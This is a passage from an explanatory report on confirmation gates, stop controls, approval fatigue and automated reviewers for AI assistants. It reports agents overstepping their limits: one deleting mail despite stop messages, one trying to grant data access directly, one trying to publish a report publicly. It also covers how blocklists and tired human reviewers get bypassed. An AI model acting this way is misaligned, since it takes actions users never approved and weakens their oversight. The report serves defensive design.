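4. If the user says yes, a separate program with permission to send mail sends exactly what the software stored. If the user says no, the software cancels the proposal and tells the assistant.
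5. The program records whether the email went out and reports the result to the user and the assistant.

With this design, Yue's assistant would have had to propose trashing several hundred emails and wait for her answer. John's small program for GREMLIN, which sends emails from templates after he approves them in Slack, works on the same principle. PromptQL sells a product with such a gate and offers no measurements of how well it works, but an assistant with no means of sending mail itself can't skip the approval step.

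The third step can fail if the user approves actions by clicking links in emails, because an assistant that reads the mailbox and has a browser could click them itself. A separate app on the user's phone is safer. For riskier actions, Vivek Vuppala recommends in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* asking for something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey tap. A passkey is a digital key that the user's device unlocks with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN. The example user could approve the 6 daily messages with an ordinary tap and use a fingerprint for the 2 purchases or deletions, which would add a few seconds a day.

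Vuppala's tests show why the fourth step needs separate permissions. His team was testing a workplace assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access directly. Nobody had attacked the assistant or told it to do this. In Vuppala's design, the assistant's connection can only check who has access, and the application refuses any attempt to change that access, whatever prompted it.

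Blocking particular commands is weaker than withholding permission. *Confirmation Fatigue and the Protocol Gap in Agentic AI Oversight* (Ou, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool whose list of forbidden commands could be bypassed in four ways, including by putting a command in a script. A personal assistant with a browser has a similar weakness. If the browser is signed in to the user's mailbox, the assistant can send an email there, and a gate on the email tool won't stop it. The user should sign the browser out of any account that a gate is meant to protect.

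### What a yes covers

Suppose the user approves an email to their sister with a list of dates attached. The approval should cover that email alone. If the assistant then changes the recipient, text or attachment, the software should treat the result as a new proposal and ask again. It should also ask again when the assistant rewrites the email at the user's request.

The gate needs to check the file's contents as well as its name, because the assistant could replace the contents of november.pdf after the user approves it. The gate can keep its own copy of the file or store a hash, a short code computed from the contents that changes if they change. Before sending the file, it computes the hash again and stops if the two hashes differ.

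A confirmation request can also misdescribe the action it covers, so the gate should write the request from its own stored record of the action and later carry out the action from that same record.

An approval should work only once, or the assistant could use it to send the email twice. But if the network fails, the assistant may not learn that its first attempt succeeded, and may try again. Vuppala's solution is to give each request a tracking number. If the assistant resubmits an approved request, the software returns the original number and doesn't create a second request, so a lost reply won't lead a shop to ship the same order twice.

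Approvals should expire too, because circumstances change. A user who says yes at noon to a dinner booking may have made other plans by six. The program that carries out the action should also check that the conditions still hold. In Vuppala's example, an employee asks to see a client's data and moves to another account before the approval arrives, so the software pauses the request for review. A personal assistant's gate could likewise check that the price is unchanged and the calendar is still free.

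If the user doesn't answer, the software should treat the silence as a no. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends a time limit with a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. If silence counted as a yes, an assistant could act without approval while the user slept, and an attacker could time an email to arrive then.

Under this rule, if the user is on a long flight, a client doesn't get a reply and a restaurant may give away the table. Companies can pass an unanswered request to a second reviewer, but few people have someone they would trust with all their mail and money. The user can reduce the problem by setting different time limits for different requests, perhaps 15 minutes for a purchase at a changing price and until the evening for an ordinary email. When the user returns, the assistant should list the expired requests, which it could keep as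 cards on the task board, so that the user can revive any that still matter.

### What the Model Context Protocol can and can't enforce

Many assistants connect to mail, calendars and other services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Its November 2025 revision requires the application that runs the assistant (the host) to get the user's explicit consent before it calls any tool. The same document says that MCP can't enforce this requirement at the protocol level.

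Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the July 2026 revision, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. It also advises host software to ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, show the user the inputs before sending them, and log what the tools do. These are all recommendations ("should") rather than requirements ("must"), and the protocol leaves the design of the user's screen to the developers.

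MCP can't enforce consent because the service at the other end never deals with the user directly. A call asking a mail service to send an email contains the tool's name, its inputs and some details about the host software, but nothing that proves anyone agreed. Ou pointed out in February that MCP had no standard message for requesting approval and no field for marking a tool that needs it, so each developer had to build a separate system. A user who connects the same mailbox to two applications may therefore have to confirm every email in one and none in the other.

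The July revision lets a service respond to a call by requesting more input, so a mail service could ask, "Delete 300 emails?" But the answer comes back through the host software, so the service still depends on that software to get the answer from a person. A tool can also be labeled read-only or destructive. MCP requires host software to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted service, so a gate shouldn't let a tool through just because it is labeled harmless.

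Account permissions, such as a read-only connection, are more dependable. Under MCP, a service can offer the assistant only the tools those permissions allow, whether or not the host software asks for confirmation.

### Signed mandates for purchases

Shops and payment companies also can't see whether the user approved a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) gives them mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorized. The signature lets the recipient check who signed a mandate and whether anyone has altered it since.

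AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses two kinds. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the assistant may buy a particular order, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that order. When the user is present, a purchase goes roughly as follows, according to AP2's *Flow Examples*:

1. The assistant fills a cart, and the shop returns a signed record of the order.
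2. The assistant prepares both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", which shows them to the user.
3. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. A hash of the order ties both of them to it.
4. The provider of the user's payment method checks the payment mandate and issues a token for this purchase.
5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
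6. The shop and its payment processor return signed receipts.

If the order changes after the user signs, the hashes no longer match and the shop must refuse the order. AP2 also forbids running the trusted surface on a language model, so the user confirms the order on a screen run by ordinary software with fixed rules.

The separation may be weaker in practice than it looks. AP2 lets one company play several or all of the roles, and lets the assistant's maker sign with its own key in the user's place. The shop then has only the maker's word that the user agreed.

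AP2 also covers purchases while the user is away. PaymentsJournal's *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of concert tickets that an agent buys the moment they go on sale. The user signs "open" mandates in advance, with limits such as a budget and a choice of payment methods. These mandates name the assistant's own key, so that another program can't use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows. When the tickets go on sale, the assistant puts together and signs an order, which the shop checks against the user's limits. If the limits don't settle whether the order is allowed, the shop can send it back for the user to approve personally. The assistant can't use the open mandates for a second order unless it has received a rejection of the first.

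An open mandate protects the user's budget better than their preferences. A limit of two tickets and $180 would let the assistant buy seats behind a pillar. That may be acceptable for a concert that sells out in minutes, but for most purchases it is easier to approve the actual order in half a minute than to think of every limit beforehand.

AP2 might have prevented Benning's unwanted swimsuit order if the shop and Instinct had both used it. It requires a checkout mandate for each order, whatever the payment method, so an order paid for with store credit would still have needed approval. It offers no protection when an assistant types a card number into an ordinary web page.

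The protocol is also unfinished. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops standards for signing in, announced that it would draw on AP2 and a similar Mastercard system, Verifiable Intent. Its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes both as a foundation to evaluate and develop further. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* reports that Mastercard and the payment company Antom have used Verifiable Intent for a real purchase, in which an agent bought a cup of coffee. This test shows that the technology can work, but not how often it stops a bad purchase.

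Mandates and receipts can serve as evidence if the user disputes a purchase. They would help a user who was sent the wrong item, but would make it harder for a user who approved carelessly to deny having agreed. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, says that credit card regulations currently provide the legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents. This is a good reason to have the assistant pay by credit card where possible.

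### Stopping the assistant

Yue's four messages failed because they were part of the conversation, so they could work only if the model read and followed them. A stop command should go to the software that runs the assistant, so that the software can end the loop without another reply from the model.

The stop command should end the current task, suspend scheduled work, stop any other agents the assistant has started, and cancel every approved action the software hasn't yet carried out. If it only ended the current task, a timer or a new email could start the assistant again. The command needs to work from the user's phone, because the user will often be away from the computer.

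Stopping the assistant can leave a job half done. If it has canceled the old dentist appointment but hasn't booked the new one, the user has no appointment. The user should still stop an assistant immediately if it is deleting mail that it shouldn't, but should check afterwards what it had finished.

If the stop command fails, the user can revoke the assistant's access at the mail service, bank or shop. This works even when the assistant's software no longer responds, though it may take a few minutes for every service to cut off open connections. Revoking access is much easier if the assistant has its own revocable access to each account. A user who has given it their password has to change it and sign out other devices. The US standards agency NIST has seen people share too many credentials with their agents, according to an August blog post that Biometric Update describes.

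A limit on speed gives the user more time to react. MCP requires services to limit how often software can call their tools, but the *Tools* page doesn't specify a limit. A gate could let the assistant trash 10 emails an hour and hold the rest until the user agrees. With this gate, Yue's assistant would have stopped after trashing 10 emails, even if she had been asleep.

### Undoing actions and keeping a log

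Some actions are easier to undo if the software delays them. The gate could hold each approved email for five minutes so the user can still cancel it. This helps people who notice a mistake just after pressing "Send", and it requires no extra attention. But an urgent message, such as "I'm running ten minutes late", would arrive too late to be useful, so the user needs a button to send such messages at once.

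The assistant should be able to move items to the trash but not empty it. Trashing a single email then meets the conditions for acting and reporting, since the user can restore it and nobody else is affected. If one of the example user's 2 daily purchases or deletions is the deletion of a single email, the number of requests falls from 8 to 7. Bulk deletions should still require the user's confirmation.

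To undo anything, the user needs to know what happened, so the gate should keep a log that the assistant can't edit. AWS recommends recording who answered each request, when the request and the answer came, what the action was and what the person decided. Vuppala adds what the person saw and any attempts that the software refused. For the email to Anna, the log might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
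|---|---|
| 9:15 | The assistant proposes an email to anna.berg@mail.example with november.pdf attached. |
| 9:15 | The gate sends the request to the user's phone and saves a copy of what it shows. |
| 9:21 | The user removes the attachment and the words "Details attached", then approves the email. |
| 9:26 | The five-minute delay ends, and the gate sends the approved version. |
| 9:26 | The mail service accepts the email. |

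If Anna received the whole calendar anyway, the user could tell from the log whether they had approved the attachment by mistake or the software had sent something they never saw. A mistaken approval would call for more careful reading or a clearer request. If the software had sent something the user never saw, the gate would need repair.

The log contains private messages and purchase details, so it needs as much protection as the mailbox. The user can limit the risk by deleting entries they no longer need, for instance after the deadline for returning goods or disputing a payment.

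## Deciding how often to ask

A confirmation step can make the assistant wait for an answer, but the user may still answer without reading the request. Someone who has just approved thirty routine actions may approve a harmful one out of habit. When deciding how often the assistant should ask, the user therefore has to consider both the time each request takes and how much attention it leaves for the others.

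### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on this kind of inattention. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment where its coding agent, Claude Code, asked permission to run commands. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test measured.

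Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. That leaves 110 that neither stopped, so a second check by people this inattentive would have added very little.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points. Those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. Many of them probably weren't reading closely, or assumed that nothing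 in a test environment could do real harm.

There are other reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to personal assistants. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making the automated reviewer its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful with their own files and money. A coding command is also harder to understand than "Send your bank statement to this address." Still, the study shows that people can miss a clearly dangerous request when they are busy with something else.

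Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone reveals little about their attention, because most commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. Still, the figures suggest that people engage more when the agent asks about something they have an opinion on.

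Many users eventually turn off permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Zhong and colleagues found that people who turn off confirmation accept the risk because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests per session. Asking too often can therefore lead users to remove the confirmation step entirely.

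### Why people stop reading

Security researchers knew about this problem long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite studies in which few people paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. This is habituation, in which people respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences. If the last 300 approval requests a user saw were all harmless, reading them carefully made no difference to the outcome, so the user probably won't read the next one carefully.

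Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for habituation in real work. They followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub, making 11,429 reviews over seven months. They divided each person's reviews into ten chronological stages. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

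The authors favor habituation as the explanation, but they did not directly measure the code's quality. If the agents improved during those months, approving more of their work was reasonable. The drop in comments fits either explanation, because reviewers mostly comment on problems, and better code has fewer of them. The study shows that people approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience with it, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

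This uncertainty matters when software offers a standing permission after a run of approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or deadline pressure instead of growing trust. A user who is offered "always allow" after twenty approvals in a row may have stopped reading the requests after ten.

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that an agent's user has to play several roles at once. Users want their task done, but they also have to give permission, check that the agent's choices are accurate and safe, and anticipate the consequences. Someone who wants a table booked before their next meeting has a reason to approve the assistant's request quickly, but as its supervisor they should slow down and check the date and the cancellation fee. A company can assign the checking to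 an employee who doesn't benefit from approval, but the user of a personal assistant usually has to do both jobs.

Mitchell and colleagues also draw on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails. A user who has left their calendar to an assistant for six months may no longer remember which Thursdays are taken. They could carefully read a request to book dinner on Thursday and still miss a clash, which is a good reason for the request to show what else is on the calendar that evening.

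If the assistant's maker also uses approvals to train the model, a hasty yes would count as a success, so the model could learn to write requests that are easy to approve rather than easy to judge. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it in a personal assistant.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate search results before using them, whereas agents take actions that people are expected to authorize, often as part of a plan already underway. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. Much of their evidence also comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays and code, so it is unclear how quickly users of a personal assistant would lose the ability to check it.

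Two of their remedies suit a personal assistant. In batch review, the assistant finishes a group of related actions and presents them together. The example user could be interrupted less often by reading the day's 6 messages in two sittings, with a button for anything urgent. In the other remedy, people record their own view before they see the agent's proposal. A user who decides to spend at most $60 on headphones before the assistant suggests a pair is less likely to talk themselves into the $95 pair. Recording a view first takes extra effort, so it is better kept for larger purchases.

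Asking less often doesn't by itself make people more careful. In the experiment by Yan, people who set rules in advance answered an average of 10.9 requests, while those who were asked about every action answered 18. The group with fewer requests blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the assistant's task, by 20.1 percentage points. Users in that group personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, and only 15 went through automatically, so the rules were not the main reason for the difference.

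These results suggest that a user who cuts the number of requests should also make the remaining ones easier to judge. They don't disprove approval fatigue, because the two groups differed in more than the number of requests, and 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

### Attention as a limited budget

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how asking more often could make an agent less safe. Software gives each proposed action a risk score and asks a person about every action above a threshold. The person catches every dangerous action until the number of requests reaches a certain capacity. After that, each further request lowers the person's reliability by two percentage points:

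> reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (requests so far − capacity)

The person's reliability never falls below 20%. With a capacity of 25 requests, they would still catch every dangerous action at the 25th request but only 30% at the 60th.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, a set deliberately weighted toward hard cases. He had labeled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking. He then varied the threshold and measured how many of these dangerous actions got through, either because the software didn't ask or because the tired reviewer approved them.

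| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the software always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, asking about every action was worse than asking about a well-chosen subset. But Turan assumed the decline in attention rather than measuring it in people, so the results show what would happen if attention did decline that way. The percentages also don't transfer to a personal assistant, because two thirds of the test actions were dangerous.

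The simulation is more useful for showing which requests reduce safety. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five. If an additional action were as likely to be dangerous as the rest, asking about it would still be safer on average than letting it through. Requests make the user less safe only when they are mostly about harmless actions, because those use up attention without preventing much harm. Most of the example user's 40 daily reads are of this kind.

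People may disagree about which actions are harmless. Two sensible users could want to confirm different actions because one minds an occasional wrong purchase less than the other. Turan had three language models label the same 125 actions, playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one labeled 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Some of the disagreement came from the different attitudes Turan gave them, so the 0.52 is weak evidence of how much real people would agree.

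An attacker could also exploit a tired user by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who had a capacity of 25. When the software asked for confirmation of 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. When it asked for confirmation of 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Asking less often therefore delays such an attack but doesn't prevent it.

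A stranger could send a personal assistant thirty meeting invitations and then slip in a request for a document. The gate could make this harder by grouping requests from the same sender, so that the user sees the thirty invitations as one item and the document request as another.

### When to check a long task

Turan's model treats each action separately, but many actions belong to a longer task. An assistant planning a weekend away might check the calendar, choose a town, compare trains and hotels, and then book. If it misreads the dates at the start, most of the later work is wasted. The user can reduce that waste by checking the work partway through, as well as confirming individual actions such as the bookings.

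Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when such checks save time. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks each. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but checking every step was no better, and one said of it, "I'd rather do it myself." When people found a wrong result, they usually reviewed the steps from the beginning, told the agent how to fix the first mistake and waited while it redid the rest.

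The formula follows the same pattern. For each possible next check, it adds up three amounts:

- the time the user needs to check the work so far;
- the chance that every step since the last check was right, multiplied by the expected time for the rest of the task;
- for each step that could contain the first mistake, the chance of that mistake, multiplied by the time to find it, correct it, redo the work and finish the task from there.

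A program calculates this total for every possible schedule, starting from the end of the task, and picks the one with the lowest expected time.

A two-step task shows the trade-off. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds, examining a step for a mistake takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 10. The example leaves out the time the user spends explaining corrections, because every mistake needs correcting no matter when the user finds it. If each step is right 90% of the time, the formula gives about 17 seconds for one check at the end and 25 seconds for a check after each step. If each step is right only half the time, the two schedules take nearly the same time, at 68 and 66 seconds.

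Longer tasks benefit more from checks along the way because a mistake can mean redoing more work. In a simulated 16-step task, the program placed a check after nearly every step when each step was right 70% of the time or less. When each step was right 99% of the time, it placed only one check, at the end. Users therefore need fewer checks as an assistant gets more reliable.

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image or played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

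Nearly all of the gain came from mistakes made early in the task, where the checks cut task time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late.

The average saving would probably be smaller in everyday use, because every task in this comparison contained a mistake. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues used for their schedule, roughly a third of the tasks would have had no mistakes, and extra checks would only have added time to those. Newer agents may also make fewer mistakes than the agents those rates came from.

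The early gains still suggest that when a task has many steps, the user should check the plan or the first few results before a personal assistant builds on them. For the weekend away, this means confirming the dates, town and budget before the assistant compares hotels. This takes perhaps half a minute, and the 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people are willing to push back at this stage.

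The formula accounts only for time. For a very reliable assistant, it would yield one check at the end, even if the assistant had to make a nonrefundable payment halfway through. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest studying mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. The user should therefore keep the gate's confirmation rules when adding early checks.

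### When the assistant chooses whether to ask

A gate requires confirmation for certain categories of action, but an assistant can also choose to ask when something looks unusual. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this choice as a game between an agent and a person. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it.

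| | The person trusts | The person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| The agent asks | The action goes ahead | The person can let it proceed, replace it or stop the agent |

Oversight works only if the agent asks for approval and the person reviews the request. If the person trusts the agent and approves without reading, the request takes up time but prevents nothing.

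In the version tested, the agent and the person share one score. They lose many points for an unsafe action and a small amount each time the agent asks or the person oversees. In one experiment, they lost 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 points each for asking and overseeing. If oversight always prevents the harm, asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of harm is above 0.4%, because asking and overseeing together lose 0.2 points, which is 0.4% of 50. This threshold is low, but it rises if the person often misses the harm.

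Overman and Bayati also prove that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking can't leave the person worse off. The game must tie the two sides' interests together in a particular way, and the person must get no separate benefit from the agent's questions. Both conditions hold if the agent and the person share a score, but the result is then almost true by definition, because whatever raises the agent's score raises the person's too. Designers can aim to meet these conditions, but the proof doesn't show that any current assistant has the same interests as its user.

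For a more realistic test, the researchers built 144 scenarios with email, payments and other tools. In one, an assistant had to give guests access to a smart lock, and risked sending access to the wrong people or leaving access open too long. The researchers trained language models on 114 scenarios and tested them on the other 30. The agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and only 3.9% of the safe ones.

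The figures are impressive, but the "human" was also a language model, trained alongside the agent. It oversaw 99.8% of the risky points and was never tired or busy. The experiment suggests that an agent can learn when to ask, at least in scenarios like those it trained on, but it did not test whether a person would read the question.

The person in this game also can't stop an agent that decides to act, so the game is a poor model for the 8 daily actions that the example user wants to confirm. The gate should always hold those. The assistant's own judgment is more useful for the other 52. For example, it might notice that a routine calendar edit would move a medical appointment. If all 52 were safe and the assistant asked about 3.9% of them, it would add about two unnecessary requests a day.

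### Sixty requests or eight

At the answer times Hossain and colleagues measured, confirming all 60 of the example user's daily actions with short requests (16.3 seconds each) takes about 16 minutes a day. Confirming only the 8 messages, purchases and deletions with fuller requests (33.2 seconds each) takes about 4.4 minutes a day, which saves about 72 hours a year.

The benefit of that time depends on how often the user catches harmful actions. Suppose the assistant proposes ten harmful actions a year, eight among the messages, purchases and deletions and two among the reads, drafts and private edits. These counts are invented. An alert user refuses 45% of harmful actions when the requests are short and 75.8% when they are fuller, as participants did in the same study. An inattentive user refuses 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did.

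| Arrangement | Time a day | Harmful actions caught, out of 10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 short requests, inattentive user | 16.3 minutes | 1.4 |
| 60 short requests, alert user | 16.3 minutes | 4.5 |
| 60 fuller requests, alert user | 33.2 minutes | 7.6 |
| 8 short requests, alert user | 2.2 minutes | 3.6 |
| 8 fuller requests, alert user | 4.4 minutes | 6.1 |

A user catches more harm with eight fuller requests than with sixty short ones, and spends about a quarter of the time. The user does better because some of the saved time goes into reading the fuller requests. If the requests are short in both cases, a user who stays alert catches 4.5 harmful actions when asked about all 60 actions and 3.6 when asked about eight.

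The result would reverse if attention never declined. A user who read 60 fuller requests a day with undiminished care would catch 7.6 harmful actions, instead of 6.1 with eight requests, and would spend 29 more minutes a day. This advantage disappears if the user's average catch rate falls from 75.8% to about 61%. Turan's curve, with a capacity of 25 and a fresh start each morning, produces almost exactly that drop. Sixty requests would then catch no more harmful actions than eight requests would, and would take seven and a half times as long.

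Real fatigue could be milder, because the example user's requests are spread over 16 waking hours rather than packed into one coding session. It could also be worse, because the user has other things to do.

The result also depends on which kinds of action are harmful. If only five of the ten harmful actions were messages, purchases or deletions, the user would catch 3.8 with the eight fuller requests, fewer than the 4.5 an alert user would catch with sixty short ones. This reversal is unlikely if the other five are reads, since the user can rarely judge a read from a request. It is more plausible if they are edits, which is another reason to confirm bulk changes and edits to medication reminders.

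The 75.8% catch rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because half of the actions in that study were harmful. The example user would answer eight requests a day, or 2,920 a year, and only eight of the year's requests (one in 365) would be harmful. Few people stay watchful for something that rare. If the user's catch rate fell to 13.6%, the requests would stop about one harmful action a year.

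At the higher rate, the user spends about 27 hours a year on confirmation and stops six harmful actions, or 4.4 hours for each action stopped. At the lower rate, stopping each one takes about 25 hours. It would be reasonable to spend several hours to keep bank balances out of a company's chat, but not to avoid one dull email.

The user can make the same comparison for each kind of action. If an hour of their time is worth $30, a fuller request costs them about 28 cents. For a restaurant booking with a $50 no-show fee, a request is worth that cost to an alert user if more than about 1 in 140 such bookings would otherwise go wrong. If the user catches only 13.6% of mistakes, the threshold rises to about 1 in 25.

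## Handing routine confirmations to an automated reviewer

A user who no longer reads confirmation requests carefully can let an automated reviewer answer some of them, since it doesn't get tired. Meta's Sentinel does this for Muse's outgoing traffic, but Anthropic has published much more about its own version, auto mode, including how often it fails.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated reviewer in March as a preview for programmers. It became the default for most paying Claude Code users in August. In October, Anthropic announced that the reviewer would become the default in most Claude apps, where it can also review emails and calendar changes. Almost all the evidence about it still comes from coding.

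### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code, each proposed action goes through a fixed series of steps, which Anthropic lists in its documentation:

1. The software looks for a rule the user has set. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or require confirmation. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because the riskiest commands would then skip the reviewer.
2. If no rule applies, the software allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, with exceptions for certain protected files.
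3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which allows or blocks it.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, the agent learns the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task, or asks the user.

In one case at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after its upload to an internal drive failed. The reviewer blocked this, and the user decided what to do next.

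The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, except lookups such as file searches. It doesn't receive the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, withholding these keeps the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps instructions planted in a web page from reaching the reviewer. A separate filter scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attack.

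In the first version, the reviewer worked in two passes. A quick pass answered only yes or no and leaned toward blocking. If it flagged an action, a slower pass reasoned about the action before deciding. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' own sessions, the second pass cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, it raised the share that the reviewer missed from 6.6% to 17%.

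The reviewer also has to decide what the user has authorized. Anthropic instructs it to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. By that standard, Benning's request to see alternative swimsuits would not have authorized a purchase. To override a block, the user has to name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers only that action.

A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "wait until I review it", which stays in force until the user lifts it. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so the limit is lost if compaction deletes the message that set it. Yue believes this happened to her instruction. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a rule that forbids the action.

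### Actions it never approves and the return to manual confirmation

Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve some actions, such as sending the user's code or passwords to an outside address. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or do it themselves. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* has a longer list for browsing. In every mode, it prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails or files. Claude's general apps allow permanent file deletion, but only with the user's explicit permission.

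If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can't change these limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. The general apps also return to manual confirmation after repeated blocks, but their help pages don't specify how many.

This limit matters because an agent that keeps trying may eventually propose something harmful that the reviewer lets through. If each harmful attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of three would succeed is 43%. Real attempts aren't independent, and a blocked agent usually switches to something safer, so the actual figure could be much lower. When nobody is there to answer, as in some automated runs, the action stays blocked and Claude continues with the rest of the task.

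### The move to email and calendars

In the general apps, users can choose a permission for each tool in a connected service. The effect of that permission also depends on the mode, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*.

| Permission for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Claude acts | Claude acts without review, unless the service marks the tool as destructive |
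| Needs approval | Claude asks the user | Claude acts unless the reviewer flags the action |
| Always ask | Claude asks the user | Claude asks the user |
| Blocked | Claude can't use the tool | Claude can't use the tool |

A third mode, Skip, removes both the user's check and the reviewer's, except for tools set to "Always ask".

A user who clicked "Always allow" for an email tool months ago, to get rid of a confirmation request, may not realize that this also exempts the tool from the automated reviewer. Unless the service marks sending as destructive, nothing checks the emails. Anyone switching to Auto should review these permissions first.

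Anthropic said on October 22 that Auto would start becoming the default the following week on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In late November its help page still described the change as "rolling out", and Manual remained the default for most large-company accounts. People who had last chosen Manual kept it. Anthropic says its published safety figures apply only to Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer judges an email to a friend. In August, before this change, TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported that Google Workspace users were divided over Claude's new ability to send Gmail messages without asking.

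### Anthropic's evidence

Besides the experiment in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, Anthropic reports three other tests of the reviewer.

It ran the first one itself, on real coding sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded how serious any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a company's live database, for example, scored 7. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual confirmation and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

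Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged all of these sessions for review, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, so the percentages don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary sessions. They also don't establish which mode is safer overall, because that depends on how often the systems flag sessions in each mode. If they flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of serious harm across all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or more experience. On the other hand, auto mode sessions can run longer, which gives each one more chances to go wrong and makes auto mode's low figure more impressive.

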